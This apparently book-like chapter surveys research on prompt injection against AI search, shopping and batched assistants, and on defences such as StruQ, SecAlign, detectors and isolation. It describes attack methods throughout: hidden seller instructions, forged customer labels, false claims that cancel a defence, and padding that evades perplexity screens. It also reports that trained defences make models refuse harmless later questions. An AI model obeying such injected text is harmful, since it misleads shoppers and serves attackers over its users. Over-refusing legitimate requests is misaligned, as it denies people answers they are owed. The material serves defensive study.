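In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested what sellers could gain from such attacks. They set up web pages for invented products, hid instructions in some of them and asked commercial search assistants for a recommendation. Without an attack, Microsoft's Bing Copilot always recommended both of two similar cameras. When one camera's page contained an attack, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other.

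An attack could make up for a product being unknown. When Bing compared an invented camera with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it recommended the invented camera 34.0 percent of the time without an attack and 59.4 percent with one. It recommended the real cameras 57.9 percent of the time.

If all the sellers do this, they may end up in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by attacking but all do worse than if nobody had. Suppose there are $n$ sellers. Let $r_A(k)$ be how often the system recommends a seller who attacks when $k$ of the others also attack, and $r_H(k)$ how often it recommends one who doesn't. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma if

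$$r_A(k) > r_H(k) \;\text{ for every } k = 0, \dots, n-1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_A(n-1) < r_H(0)$$

The first condition means that a seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do. The second means that a seller is worse off when everyone attacks than when no one does.

Nestaas and colleagues varied how many of four competing product pages contained an attack. On both Bing and Perplexity, another AI search service, which they ran with Claude 3 Opus, a seller always gained by adding an attack, but when all four did, each appeared less often than when all the pages were honest. Claude 3 Opus often recommended nothing when several pages contained attacks. This resembles the result of an attack meant to make the model refuse, except that none of these attackers wanted a refusal.

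The second condition can hold because the number of recommendations isn't fixed. An assistant can recommend four honest products at once, or none. If it always had to choose exactly one of four equally good products, each seller would average a quarter of the recommendations whether nobody attacked or everybody attacked equally well. The sellers would have wasted effort on their attacks, but wouldn't have lost any recommendations. Shoppers could still lose, because products are rarely equally good in practice and the best attack would count for more than the best product.

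In a related test, models chose between plugins that fetch the news. A neutral plugin was described as collecting articles from many sources, while the others each offered a single source, such as the BBC or CNN. Claude 3 Opus chose the neutral plugin by default. A single attack could override this preference, but when several plugins attacked, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none. The attackers had rarely been chosen before, so their position mostly didn't change. GPT-4 Turbo, which could choose several plugins at once, mostly ignored the neutral one. With that model, every single-source plugin had a reason to attack, but when they all attacked, they were selected less often in total, which is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

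Sellers can also attack one another directly. Ordinary search engine optimisation offers few ways to push a competitor down, but a seller can use text on one page to tell an AI assistant to ignore another. Nestaas and colleagues tested a page with an instruction to promote one news site and suppress all others. Bing obeyed at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 percent for attacks on a product's own page. In 80 percent of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page that contained the instruction. A seller could therefore put the attack on an apparently unrelated site and deny responsibility.

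These systems are from 2024. The researchers wrote all the attacks and asked the assistants to look at the researchers' own website, which real shoppers wouldn't do. The experiment measures the incentives real sellers would face, but not whether sellers would act on them.

### Whether sellers could agree to stop

In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, each seller does better by attacking. Sellers who meet repeatedly have a reason to hold back, because an attack now can provoke attacks later. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses this as an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, accounting for the cost of an attack, its chance of success and the damage that widespread manipulation does to the market. It concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to attack.

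A simplified version of the game shows how this is possible. Suppose each seller earns $R$ a day when all are honest, $T$ on a day when it is the only one to attack, and $P$ when all attack. If one attack makes everybody attack from then on, honesty pays only if the seller cares enough about the future:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T - R}{T - P}$$

$\delta$ is the value today of one unit of income tomorrow. Let $R$ be 10. If attacks always work, a lone attacker gains 8, so $T$ is 18, and if everyone attacks, each loses 4, so $P$ is 6. Honesty then requires $\delta$ to be at least $8/12$, or 0.67. If a defence makes attacks work only half as often, the gain falls to 4 and the loss to 2, so the threshold is $4/6$, still 0.67. It doesn't change because the defence halves both the gain from attacking and the punishment for it.

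This exact balance holds only if attacks are free. If each attack costs 1, halving the success rate lowers the threshold from 0.58 to 0.50, and an attack that works less than one time in eight loses money from the start. The paper's proposals include making attacks increasingly expensive and using reputation systems to reward long-term honesty.

The threat of retaliation also depends on sellers noticing when somebody attacks. If Ben hides an instruction in white text on his page, a competing seller may notice only that she has fewer customers, and she might retaliate against the wrong competitor. Sellers might also suspect an attack that never happened and attack an honest competitor in response.

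### A simulated market with newer models

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested some newer shopping agents in a market simulated by Microsoft and Arizona State University. Agents acting for customers search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with agents acting for the businesses, and pay for one of the offers. The researchers let a business add one of five kinds of manipulation to its description and compared the payments it received with those it received when its description was honest.

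Three of the manipulations were familiar from advertising: fake awards, invented customer reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two were prompt injections. One was an instruction to the customer's agent to choose the business regardless of what else it found, and the other was a fake emergency alert that competitors were under investigation or closed for health reasons.

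Customer agents running on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the manipulating business when exposed to the injections. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although in the restaurant market Gemini still sent the manipulator an average of 1.6 of a possible 3 payments in response to the fake emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the five manipulations.

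In a market of agents like Claude Sonnet 4.5, a business would gain nothing from these manipulations, so they would fail the first condition for a prisoner's dilemma. A better attack might still work, since Guo and colleagues found that text from a trained attacker model sometimes worked on GPT-5.4, although fixed templates never did. Bansal and colleagues report no test in which all the businesses manipulated their descriptions at once, so their experiment can't show whether the second condition holds for any model. The businesses also didn't learn from earlier sales, whereas real competitors would.

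A business could gain a large advantage without any manipulation by replying first. Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller when GPT-4.1 acted in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Each business therefore has a reason to invest in faster replies. If all of them become equally fast, none gains an advantage, and the customer's agent still buys without comparing the offers.

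## Labelling, ranking and screening sources inside one input

The retailer batches its customers' requests to save money, so it probably wants to protect Carla from Ben without giving up batching. Several defences keep everyone's text in a single input. Some mark where each party's text begins and ends, some train the model to rank its sources, and others check for an attack before the model answers.

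### Labels made of ordinary text

The simplest label is a line such as "Customer 2:" before Ben's request, but Ben can type a label too. If he writes "Customer 3:" in the middle of his message, the software turns it into the same tokens as the program's own label. The model then receives two requests under that label and can't distinguish the program's label from Ben's.

The program could delete anything that looks like a label from customers' messages, but it would also have to catch misspelled and translated labels, which may work just as well on a model. A better method is to add a random code to the real labels and change it for every batch, so that Ben can't guess it. This makes the boundaries reliable, but the model can still ignore them.

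Accurately marking the boundaries between sources did little to stop *ObliInjection*, the attack that works regardless of the order of the sources. When Wang and colleagues put a numbered label in front of every review, the average attack success rate (ASR) across seven open-weight models, with one contaminated review in 100, fell only from 99.0 to 96.3 percent.

Delimiters helped more against simpler attacks. Qin and colleagues compared six versions of a prompt, each of which adds one precaution to the version before. They trained a classifier to predict whether an attack would succeed, and scored each version as one minus the average predicted probability of success. A score near 1 therefore means that few attacks should work. The scores closely matched the actual success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.99. This table gives the averages over four tasks:

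| Model | Plain prompt | Separate roles | Delimiters | Output label | Task restated | Explicit warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.420 | 0.392 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.473 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.605 | 0.573 | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.422 | 0.301 | 0.428 | 0.502 | 0.737 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.355 | 0.287 | 0.452 | 0.510 | 0.770 | 0.814 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.436 | 0.537 | 0.748 | 0.800 |
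| Qwen3-32B | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.390 | 0.455 | 0.748 | 0.837 |

Adding delimiters roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's score but made almost no difference to the two smallest models. Restating the task after the data produced the largest gain for every model. This is easy when the retailer wrote the only task, but in the batch each customer's request is a task, so restating them all would repeat Ben's order to advertise his shop. The only instruction the retailer could safely restate is its own, to answer each customer separately.

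### Telling the model that the queries are independent

Yue and Yao used BatchSafeBench to test a defence in which the model is instructed, before the batch, to treat each query as a request from a different user and to ignore anything in one query that is meant to affect the others. They then attacked this defence by adding to the malicious query a false claim that all the questions came from one person and that the earlier instruction no longer applied.

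This table gives the average ASR in percent:

| Model | No defence | With the instruction | With the instruction and the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 46.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2 | 52.8 | 84.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8 | 55.4 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 57.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 inputs) | 96.8 | 85.7 | 91.5 |

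Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed below 2 percent even when the attacker tried to cancel the defence. The model's accuracy under reasoning attacks on the maths problems rose from 38.4 to 95.0 percent, almost its level without an attack. The instruction did little for the small models. It halved GPT-4o's rate, but the false statement undid most of that gain. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning covered only how to solve the problems and did not mention the instruction.

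The false statement works on a model that has no record of who sent each query. The retailer's program has that record, but here it passes it to the model only as another sentence, which Ben can contradict.

If BatchSafeBench's rates include the attacker's own answer, Claude's 0.7 percent means it also ignored the instruction when answering the person who gave it. A customer who asks two things in one message and wants "every answer in Spanish" might then get English. The defence also includes an instruction to disregard system-wide directives, which could include the retailer's own. Yue and Yao measured accuracy with this defence only on attacked batches, so its effect on ordinary customers is unknown.

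### Reserved tokens and ranked sources

Role markers are *reserved tokens*, which only the program can insert. If Ben types the name of one, the software encodes it as ordinary characters, so he can't forge the marker exactly. The model still has to learn in training what the marker means.

To teach a model an instruction hierarchy, a developer trains it on inputs in which sources with different labels give conflicting instructions. For example, a system message might tell the model to discuss only phones, while a user asks for a poem about the sea. The training favours the response that follows the higher-ranked source, which here is the system message. If the user asks for a poem about phones instead, there is no conflict, and the model should write it.

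The ranking helps only if the program puts each piece of text under the right marker. In the six-version comparison by Qin and colleagues, giving the instruction and the data separate roles lowered the scores of four models and left the other two unchanged, perhaps because the untrusted data then filled the whole user message, which the models had learned to obey. A similar problem arose in OpenClaw, which gave strangers in a group chat the same role as the agent's owner.

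No ranking of this kind can separate Ana, Ben and Carla, because they are equal users.

### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign are training methods that divide input into only two parts, instructions and data. In StruQ, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the program puts the application's instruction in one field and the outside text in another, marks each with reserved delimiters, and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the outside text. The developer then trains the model to follow the instruction field even when the data field contains an order.

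SecAlign starts from similar inputs but gives the model two responses to compare. The preferred one, $y_w$, carries out the assigned task. The other, $y_l$, carries out the injected one. The training method, *direct preference optimization*, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and the model becomes twice as likely to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the other, the loss falls to 0.22. The model therefore learns both what to write and what to avoid.

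StruQ and SecAlign both work fairly well against plain orders. In the experiments on blocker documents, an order to refuse succeeded at most 5 percent of the time against SecAlign. Both methods are much less effective against optimised text. On Llama 3 8B, *ObliInjection* succeeded 99.4 percent of the time without a defence, 77.9 percent with StruQ and 63.8 percent with SecAlign. The filter deletes only exact copies of the real delimiters, so the researchers instead used ordinary tokens with the most similar *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

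Wang and colleagues then trained the SecAlign model further on 5,000 examples, half of which contained their attack. The attack's success rate fell to 53.3 percent, but rose to 81.0 percent when they slightly changed its form, so the extra training had protected the model mainly against the version used in training.

The two fields also work far better for summarizing reviews than for handling a batch of customer requests. The retailer can put all the reviews in the data field, because the model should obey none of them. If it puts the customers' requests there, a well-trained model will ignore all three. The instruction field is also unsuitable for the requests, because the model has learned to follow everything there, including Ben's order.

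### Defences that learn surface cues

A model trained against prompt injection may learn what attacks usually look like instead of what makes them harmful. For example, attacks in the training data often come late in the input, so a model can do well in training by distrusting whatever comes last. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by changing one feature of a harmless prompt at a time.

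The effect that made Llama 3 refuse most second questions after StruQ training also appeared in the other combinations. This table gives the percentage of harmless exam questions each model refused when a prompt contained two:

| Model and training | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, none | 2.7 | 2.3 |
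| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

When a prompt contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ was less likely to answer a question the later it appeared. If the retailer used such a model and always listed customers in order of arrival, the last to arrive would usually get the worst service.

The training lowered accuracy even on the first questions, where position was not a problem. Llama 3 answered 68 percent of them correctly before training, 60 percent after StruQ and 55 percent after SecAlign. Mistral fell from 45.5 percent to about 30 percent with either method.

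Certain words can also cause a defence to reject harmless text. Li and colleagues tested filters on 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. The commercial filter LakeraGuard rejected 58.5 percent of these, compared with 9.1 percent of ordinary harmless prompts, and ProtectAI's filter rejected 53.9 percent, compared with 13.8 percent. When they removed the words from the 113 prompts, ProtectAI's rate fell to 23.8 percent and LakeraGuard's to 47.7 percent. The words therefore explain most of ProtectAI's extra rejections but less than a quarter of LakeraGuard's, although Li and colleagues attribute both gaps to them. Other differences between the two sets of prompts could explain the rest.

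Customers often use such words. Carla might write "please ignore my previous message, I've found the receipt", and a filter that reacts to the phrase would treat her as the attacker.

### Detecting an attacked batch

A detector can use the model's internal activity instead of the input text. Yue and Yao trained one on the numbers in the model's last layer at the last position of the batch. These numbers can depend on every earlier token, so they can hold information about the whole input. The detector classifies the batch as attacked or clean from a weighted sum of the numbers, using weights learned in training.

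They trained it once on batches containing the same attack instructions as the test and once on batches containing 20 different ones. The second setup is more realistic because a retailer doesn't know what Ben will write. With known attacks, accuracy was 98.1 percent on Llama 3.2 3B and 94.3 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. With new attacks, it was 92.1 percent on Qwen. The paper reports 93.2 percent for Llama, but the four figures behind that average are identical to Qwen's results for known attacks, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The paper's summary puts accuracy above 95 percent, which is true only for Llama with known attacks.

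The paper gives no separate rate of false alarms, and accuracy alone can't tell a retailer how many alarms to expect. Suppose a fraction $p$ of queries is malicious, so that a random batch of $n$ contains an attack with probability $a = 1 - (1-p)^n$. If the detector catches a fraction $t$ of attacked batches and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of clean ones, the share of its alarms that are false is

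$$\frac{f\,(1-a)}{f\,(1-a) + t\,a}$$

Suppose one query in 100 is malicious, each batch holds five queries, and the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of batches that contain an attack and 95 percent of clean ones. Out of 10,000 batches, about 490 contain an attack, and the detector catches 466 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,510 clean batches, so about half of its alarms are false. If only one query in 1,000 is malicious, 91 percent of its alarms are false.

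The result depends heavily on which kind of mistake the detector makes. A detector that flags 1 percent of clean batches and misses 9 percent of attacked ones also has an accuracy of 95 percent on a test with equal numbers of each. If one query in 100 were malicious, only 18 percent of its alarms would be false.

Yue and Yao suggest that a provider process the queries in a flagged batch one by one. Every customer still gets an answer, and a false alarm only means extra calls for the retailer. If the retailer rejected flagged batches instead, Ben could set off the detector on purpose to get every query in his batch refused.

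### Unnatural text and known answers

Text optimised by a search algorithm often looks like gibberish, so a program can screen segments by their perplexity. For a segment of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The program flags any segment above a threshold. Wang and colleagues set theirs so that it would flag fewer than 1 percent of honest reviews.

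Perplexity is an average, so adding ordinary text to an attack can hide it from the screen. Suppose 50 tokens of attack text have a perplexity of 291, the average for the blocker documents that Shafran and colleagues made. If Ben puts 200 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 16 in front of them, the perplexity of the whole segment is only about 29. Wang and colleagues did much the same by adding an invented review to each attack, and the screen missed 92.6 percent of the contaminated reviews.

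A *known-answer test* checks whether a segment of text diverts a model from its instructions. The program gives a model a secret word, tells it to repeat the word, and appends the segment. If the model leaves the word out, the segment has presumably diverted it. DataSentinel makes the test more sensitive by using a model trained to be easily diverted. In *ObliInjection*, the attacker discarded candidate texts that DataSentinel caught and kept searching. DataSentinel missed 79.6 percent of the final texts. The texts adapted to evade screening still controlled the summary at least 85 percent of the time on each of five models.

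How well the test works also depends on the checking model. Qin and colleagues measured how well the test separated attacked inputs from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.98 with Gemma 2 2B and Mistral Nemo, which are easily diverted by attacks, but 0.5 with all three Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 models repeated the secret word whether or not there was an attack.

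With Qwen3-8B, the known-answer test nonetheless let no attacks through in a later experiment. Its scores are consistent with rejecting every input, clean or not. DataSentinel showed a milder form of the same problem in tests by Wang and colleagues, a different group who built the detector AgentWatcher. On a passage-retrieval task with no attack, the system's accuracy fell from 100 percent without a defence to 8 percent with DataSentinel. The attack success rate fell to zero, so a retailer that looked only at that figure would have seen a complete success.

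### Screening by attention

BASIS, the detector that Qin and colleagues built, uses the model's attention. It takes the weights from the last position of the input, before the model writes anything. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $S_{\text{ins}}$ be the total weight on the developer's instructions and $S_{\text{data}}$ the total weight on the outside text. The detector calculates

$$\rho_{l,h} = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

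where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means that the head attends mostly to the instructions. Two simple classifiers then use the ratios of all the heads. One estimates whether the input contains an injected instruction, and the other whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both estimates are high.

The second classifier matters because many attacks fail anyway. When Qwen3-8B had a plain prompt and was judging whether text was positive or negative, 322 of 500 attacks did not change its behaviour. A detector that rejected every injection would have discarded all of those inputs, even though the model could handle them. BASIS rejected 12.4 percent of them and let through 8 successful attacks. Across six models and four tasks, it caught 93.2 percent of the attacks that would have worked, rejected 18.4 percent of those that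 wouldn't, and rejected no clean inputs.

The classifier that detects injections and the one that predicts whether they will succeed used largely different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, about ten heads were enough for detection, but predicting success took 100 to 300. This agrees with the earlier evidence that detecting an injection and following it are separate steps.

Qin and colleagues also let an attacker see the detector's scores and search for text that would lower them. The best attack got past BASIS in 24 percent of 50 attempts, compared with 0.6 percent for ordinary attacks. BASIS needs access to the model's attention weights, which a retailer that rents a closed model doesn't have.

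A more basic problem in a shared input is that the ratio doesn't change when attention shifts from one customer to another, because all three customers' messages count as data. Suppose a head gives 20 percent of its weight to the retailer's text, 30 to Ana's message, 30 to Ben's and 20 to Carla's. The ratio is 0.20, and it stays at 0.20 if 15 points move from Ana's message to Ben's. A program could calculate a share for each customer instead, but a long or complicated question would also raise its author's share.

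### Screening by rules

AgentWatcher checks an agent's proposed action against written rules. It first looks for the text that led to the action. For each token in the outside text, it averages the attention from the tokens of the proposed action. It finds the three short passages with the highest averages and keeps them, along with the 150 tokens before each and the 50 after. A second model then reads only these excerpts, at most 630 tokens in total, along with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules.

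The rules forbid, among other things, requests beyond the assigned task and text that poses as a system message, which covers many false status messages. The model has to explain its decision and quote the injected instruction so a person can check its reasoning.

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22 percent to 1 percent or less, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell only from 73 to 71 percent. When Qwen3-4B summarised government reports, the success rate of plain malicious instructions fell from 86 to 6 percent. A check takes about eight seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so Wang and colleagues suggest using it only before risky actions, such as sending money.

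They also tested several attacks on the second model. One imitated the markers around the untrusted text to make the injected instruction appear to lie outside it, and succeeded 7 percent of the time. Another redefined prompt injection so narrowly that the attack no longer counted, and reached 9 percent. Two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the attack reached 6 and 8 percent. These tests covered one dataset of code, and none used a gradient search like that of *ObliInjection*, so a stronger attacker could succeed more often.

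The errors on harmless text are more troubling for a shared agent. In one test, an agent buying pencils for a user named Emma found an email from Alice that asked Emma to buy her a light bulb and included account details. AgentWatcher flagged the request as an injection. The request broke several rules, but it could also have been an ordinary favour between friends. Wang and colleagues conclude that such cases may be impossible to settle without knowing how far to trust the source.

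The retailer would face this problem in every batch. If the assigned task is to answer Ana, Carla's question falls outside that task, and the rules forbid answering it. If the task is to answer everybody, the rules need to specify which of Ben's sentences concern only Ben.

### How well current models resist one attacker

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which participants made about 272,000 attempted attacks against 13 models. The agents worked in 41 scenarios that involved using tools, writing code or operating a computer. In each scenario, participants could fill one marked gap in a single outside source, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

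The attacks succeeded 8,648 times and worked on every model, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent of attempts. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

A low success rate per attempt doesn't stop an attacker who keeps trying. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so a constant chance per attempt is a reasonable approximation. If attempts were also independent, an attacker with a success rate of 8.5 percent would need about 8 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5 percent, they would need about 140. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure.

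The rates don't translate directly into risks for a retailer. Participants saw the conversation before they wrote their attacks and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers often lack. But an attack that did harm and left a trace in the reply usually counted as a failure. Participants also chose when to submit an attempt for judging and submitted only about a quarter of their attempts, so a few successes may have gone uncounted.

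All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests suggest that resistance still depends on the attacker's method. GPT-5.4, for example, resisted Guo and colleagues' fixed templates but did not always resist text generated by their trained attacker model.

### Why resistance to an attacker is not fairness between users

In the competition, one party was clearly the user, and the attacker wanted something the user didn't. A model could resist every attack by always preferring the user's message to outside text. That rule doesn't help when Ben and Carla are both users and the model has to follow each of them on their own affairs.

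A defence can also achieve a low ASR by treating legitimate users badly. If a model ignores everything after the first request, Ben can't harm Carla from second place, but Carla doesn't get an answer either. The Llama 3 model with StruQ came close to this. It answered 94 percent of the exam questions in first place but only 10 percent of those in second. Its overall refusal rate of 48 percent could be mistaken for general overcaution.

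Such a defence may even help an attacker. If a filter penalises late requests or certain words, Ben can get his advertisement through in an early, polite message, while Carla's harmless question is rejected. If two customers both attack, stopping one might make the other more likely to succeed, but none of the defence tests described here included two attackers with different aims.

A test of fairness would need several legitimate users, each with a request. The retailer could run the same batch of messages in every order and count how often each customer gets a correct answer. It could then replace Ben's message with others, some harmless and some not, and check whether Ana's and Carla's results change. The main measure would be the rate of correct answers for the customer who fares worst. For the StruQ model with two exam questions, the customer in second place would get a correct answer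 no more than 10 percent of the time, even without an attack from Ben.

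## Reading each party's text separately

The retailer can also use *isolation*, which means processing each party's text in a separate model call or context so that it can't directly affect the others. Labels and detectors leave everyone's text in one input and rely on a model to treat it properly. With isolation, Ben's words aren't in the input when the model answers Carla, so her answer can't depend on them.

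### One call per customer

The program sends three inputs instead of one. Each contains the retailer's instructions and one customer's request, and the program returns each answer to the account that sent the request.

Reading each party's text separately prevents the attacks on a batch described so far. Ben's order to advertise his shop in every answer affects only his own answer. His forged notice that requests 1 and 3 are closed has no effect, because the calls that handle those requests don't contain it. If he sends a refusal trigger, he loses his receipt, but the others still get their answers.

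The calls must not share anything else that Ben can write to. If the assistant saves notes from every call in one long-term memory, Ben's instruction can reach Carla through that memory, just as a rule planted on Discord reached X in the ElizaOS test. Isolation also doesn't protect against instructions in other text in Carla's own call, such as a repair shop's web page that the assistant reads for her.

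### What separate calls cost

Suppose the retailer's prefix is 4,000 tokens long and ten customers each send 100 tokens. Batching them into one call takes 5,000 input tokens. Ten separate calls take 41,000, because each one repeats the prefix.

*Prompt caching* removes most of the difference in cost. The model's provider stores the result of processing the start of an input and reuses it when a later input begins with exactly the same text. If reading the prefix from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price, nine reads cost as much as 3,600 ordinary tokens. Adding the first full-price prefix and the ten requests brings the total cost to that of 8,600 ordinary tokens.

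That total leaves out the charge for writing to the cache. For a prefix of $T$ tokens and $n$ requests of $t$ tokens each, the cost in ordinary input tokens is

$$wT + (n-1)\,cT + nt$$

where $w$ is the price of writing a token to the cache and $c$ the price of reading one, both as multiples of the normal price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed $w$ as 1.25 in early December 2026 for a cache that lasts five minutes, or 2 for one that lasts an hour. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed 1.25 for 30 minutes and 2.5 for 12 hours in late November. Reading is now often cheaper than a tenth of the normal price. This table uses the shorter cache in each case:

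| Method | Read price | Equivalent input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One batch | – | 5,000 |
| Ten calls, no cache | – | 41,000 |
| Ten calls, Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra | 0.1 | 9,600 |
| Ten calls, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.05 | 7,800 |
| Ten calls, Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.025 | 6,900 |

On Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens, the input for all ten customers costs 2.0 cents in a batch and 3.1 cents in separate calls. If the retailer is busy enough to keep the prefix cached all day, batches get cheaper too, and the comparison becomes 1,200 tokens for a batch against 3,000 for separate calls.

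The retailer has to put the shared prefix before the customer's text, because the cache match ends at the first difference in the text. On Anthropic's newest models, the prefix must have at least 512 tokens. The cache becomes available only once the first response has started, so the program should send one request, wait for the response to begin, and then send the other nine. If it sends all ten at once, the retailer may be charged for writing the prefix to the cache ten times, which would cost more than not caching at all.

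Output could affect the cost more than any of this. In the tests by Srivastava and colleagues, batches of 15 saved about 2,240 reasoning tokens per query. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the models in the table. If a current model saved as much per query in batches of ten, ten separate calls would cost the equivalent of another 112,000 input tokens. A retailer whose model writes long reasoning should measure its output before deciding that isolation is cheap.

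### Splitting a group chat by task

A support channel is harder to divide than a batch, because several people may be working on the same problem. Patlan and colleagues tested a defence in MURMUR, where one user's forged rule often took effect for others. When a user first writes to the agent, a small model (GPT-4o-mini) decides whether the message belongs to an existing task or starts a new one. The agent then reads only the messages and tool results from that user's task group.

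No attack succeeded in any of the three environments. The effect on ordinary work was mixed. This table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4.1 solved:

| Environment | Shared history | History split by task |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.7 | 44.1 |
| Office | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| Slack | 81.3 | 66.7 |

Patlan and colleagues attribute the losses to grouping errors, which can hide messages that a user needs. The Slack environment has only 21 tasks, so its drop is about three tasks.

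The attackers in this test did not try to join a victim's group. Ben might manage it by writing that he was helping Carla with her cracked screen, because the small model decides from what people write. He could also open several accounts and have each pose as part of a different task. Patlan and colleagues leave attacks on a chosen group to future work.

The defence also can't protect people who share a task. In the airline task where only the customer's companion knows the booking number, the agent has to read messages from both people. If the companion also posted a rule about where to send refunds, the agent would read that rule while serving the customer. Reading their messages separately would stop the attack, but then the agent couldn't find the booking.

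### Merging the results

Summarizing reviews takes another step, because the retailer wants one result from many texts. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a *map-reduce* design in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. A separate model call reads each review (the map step), and the program then merges the results (the reduce step). They consider the merge safe if it uses either ordinary code that one bad input can't distort much or a second model that receives only results in a format with no room for instructions, such as numbers.

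For the phone reviews, the model could answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each review in a separate call, such as whether the reviewer likes the battery, and code could count the answers. If 60 of the 99 honest reviewers like it, Ben can make the total 60 or 61 out of 100. In *ObliInjection*, a single reviewer could dictate the whole summary. Ben can still control how his own review is counted, but he could do that by writing an ordinary review. Counting the answers doesn't stop him from posting fifty reviews from fifty accounts and having them all counted.

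The fixed questions also limit what shoppers learn. If nobody thought to ask about overheating, the summary won't mention it, however many reviewers complain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose the questions, which is safe as long as that model doesn't read the reviews first.

If the retailer instead has each call write a sentence and a second model combine the sentences into a paragraph, the attack becomes possible again. Ben can use his review to tell the first model to put a command in its sentence, and the second model then reads that command in the same input as the sentences about everybody else's reviews.

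In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested attacks of this kind on six agents that analysed financial documents together. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its assigned role. Attacks carried in messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time, and attacks that corrupted the merging of results, 28 percent. These are the highest rates among three models from 2024, so the typical rates were probably lower.

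When they had the agents sign their messages and record where each one came from, the success rate for messages between agents fell to 2.8 percent. A signature stops an outsider from forging a message, but an agent that has followed Ben's order will sign the resulting sentence like any other. The retailer would do better to keep such sentences out of the merge.

### Voting on an answer

When a question has a definite answer, the merge can be a vote. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a system called RobustRAG that gives each retrieved passage its own model call and then combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, suppose the honest passages give $v_1$ votes to the leading answer and $v_2$ to the runner-up. If $k'$ passages are malicious, they can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up, so the leader is certain to win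 if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

This holds whatever the attacker writes, even with full knowledge of the system.

Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear at least $\min(0.2\,n,\,3)$ times, where $n$ is the number of calls that gave an answer instead of "I don't know". A final model call then answers the question from these keywords alone. If all ten calls answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so one malicious passage can't introduce a keyword by itself. If only five answer, a keyword needs to appear in just one, which may explain why some attacks still succeeded. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate calls give to each possible next token, so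 one passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

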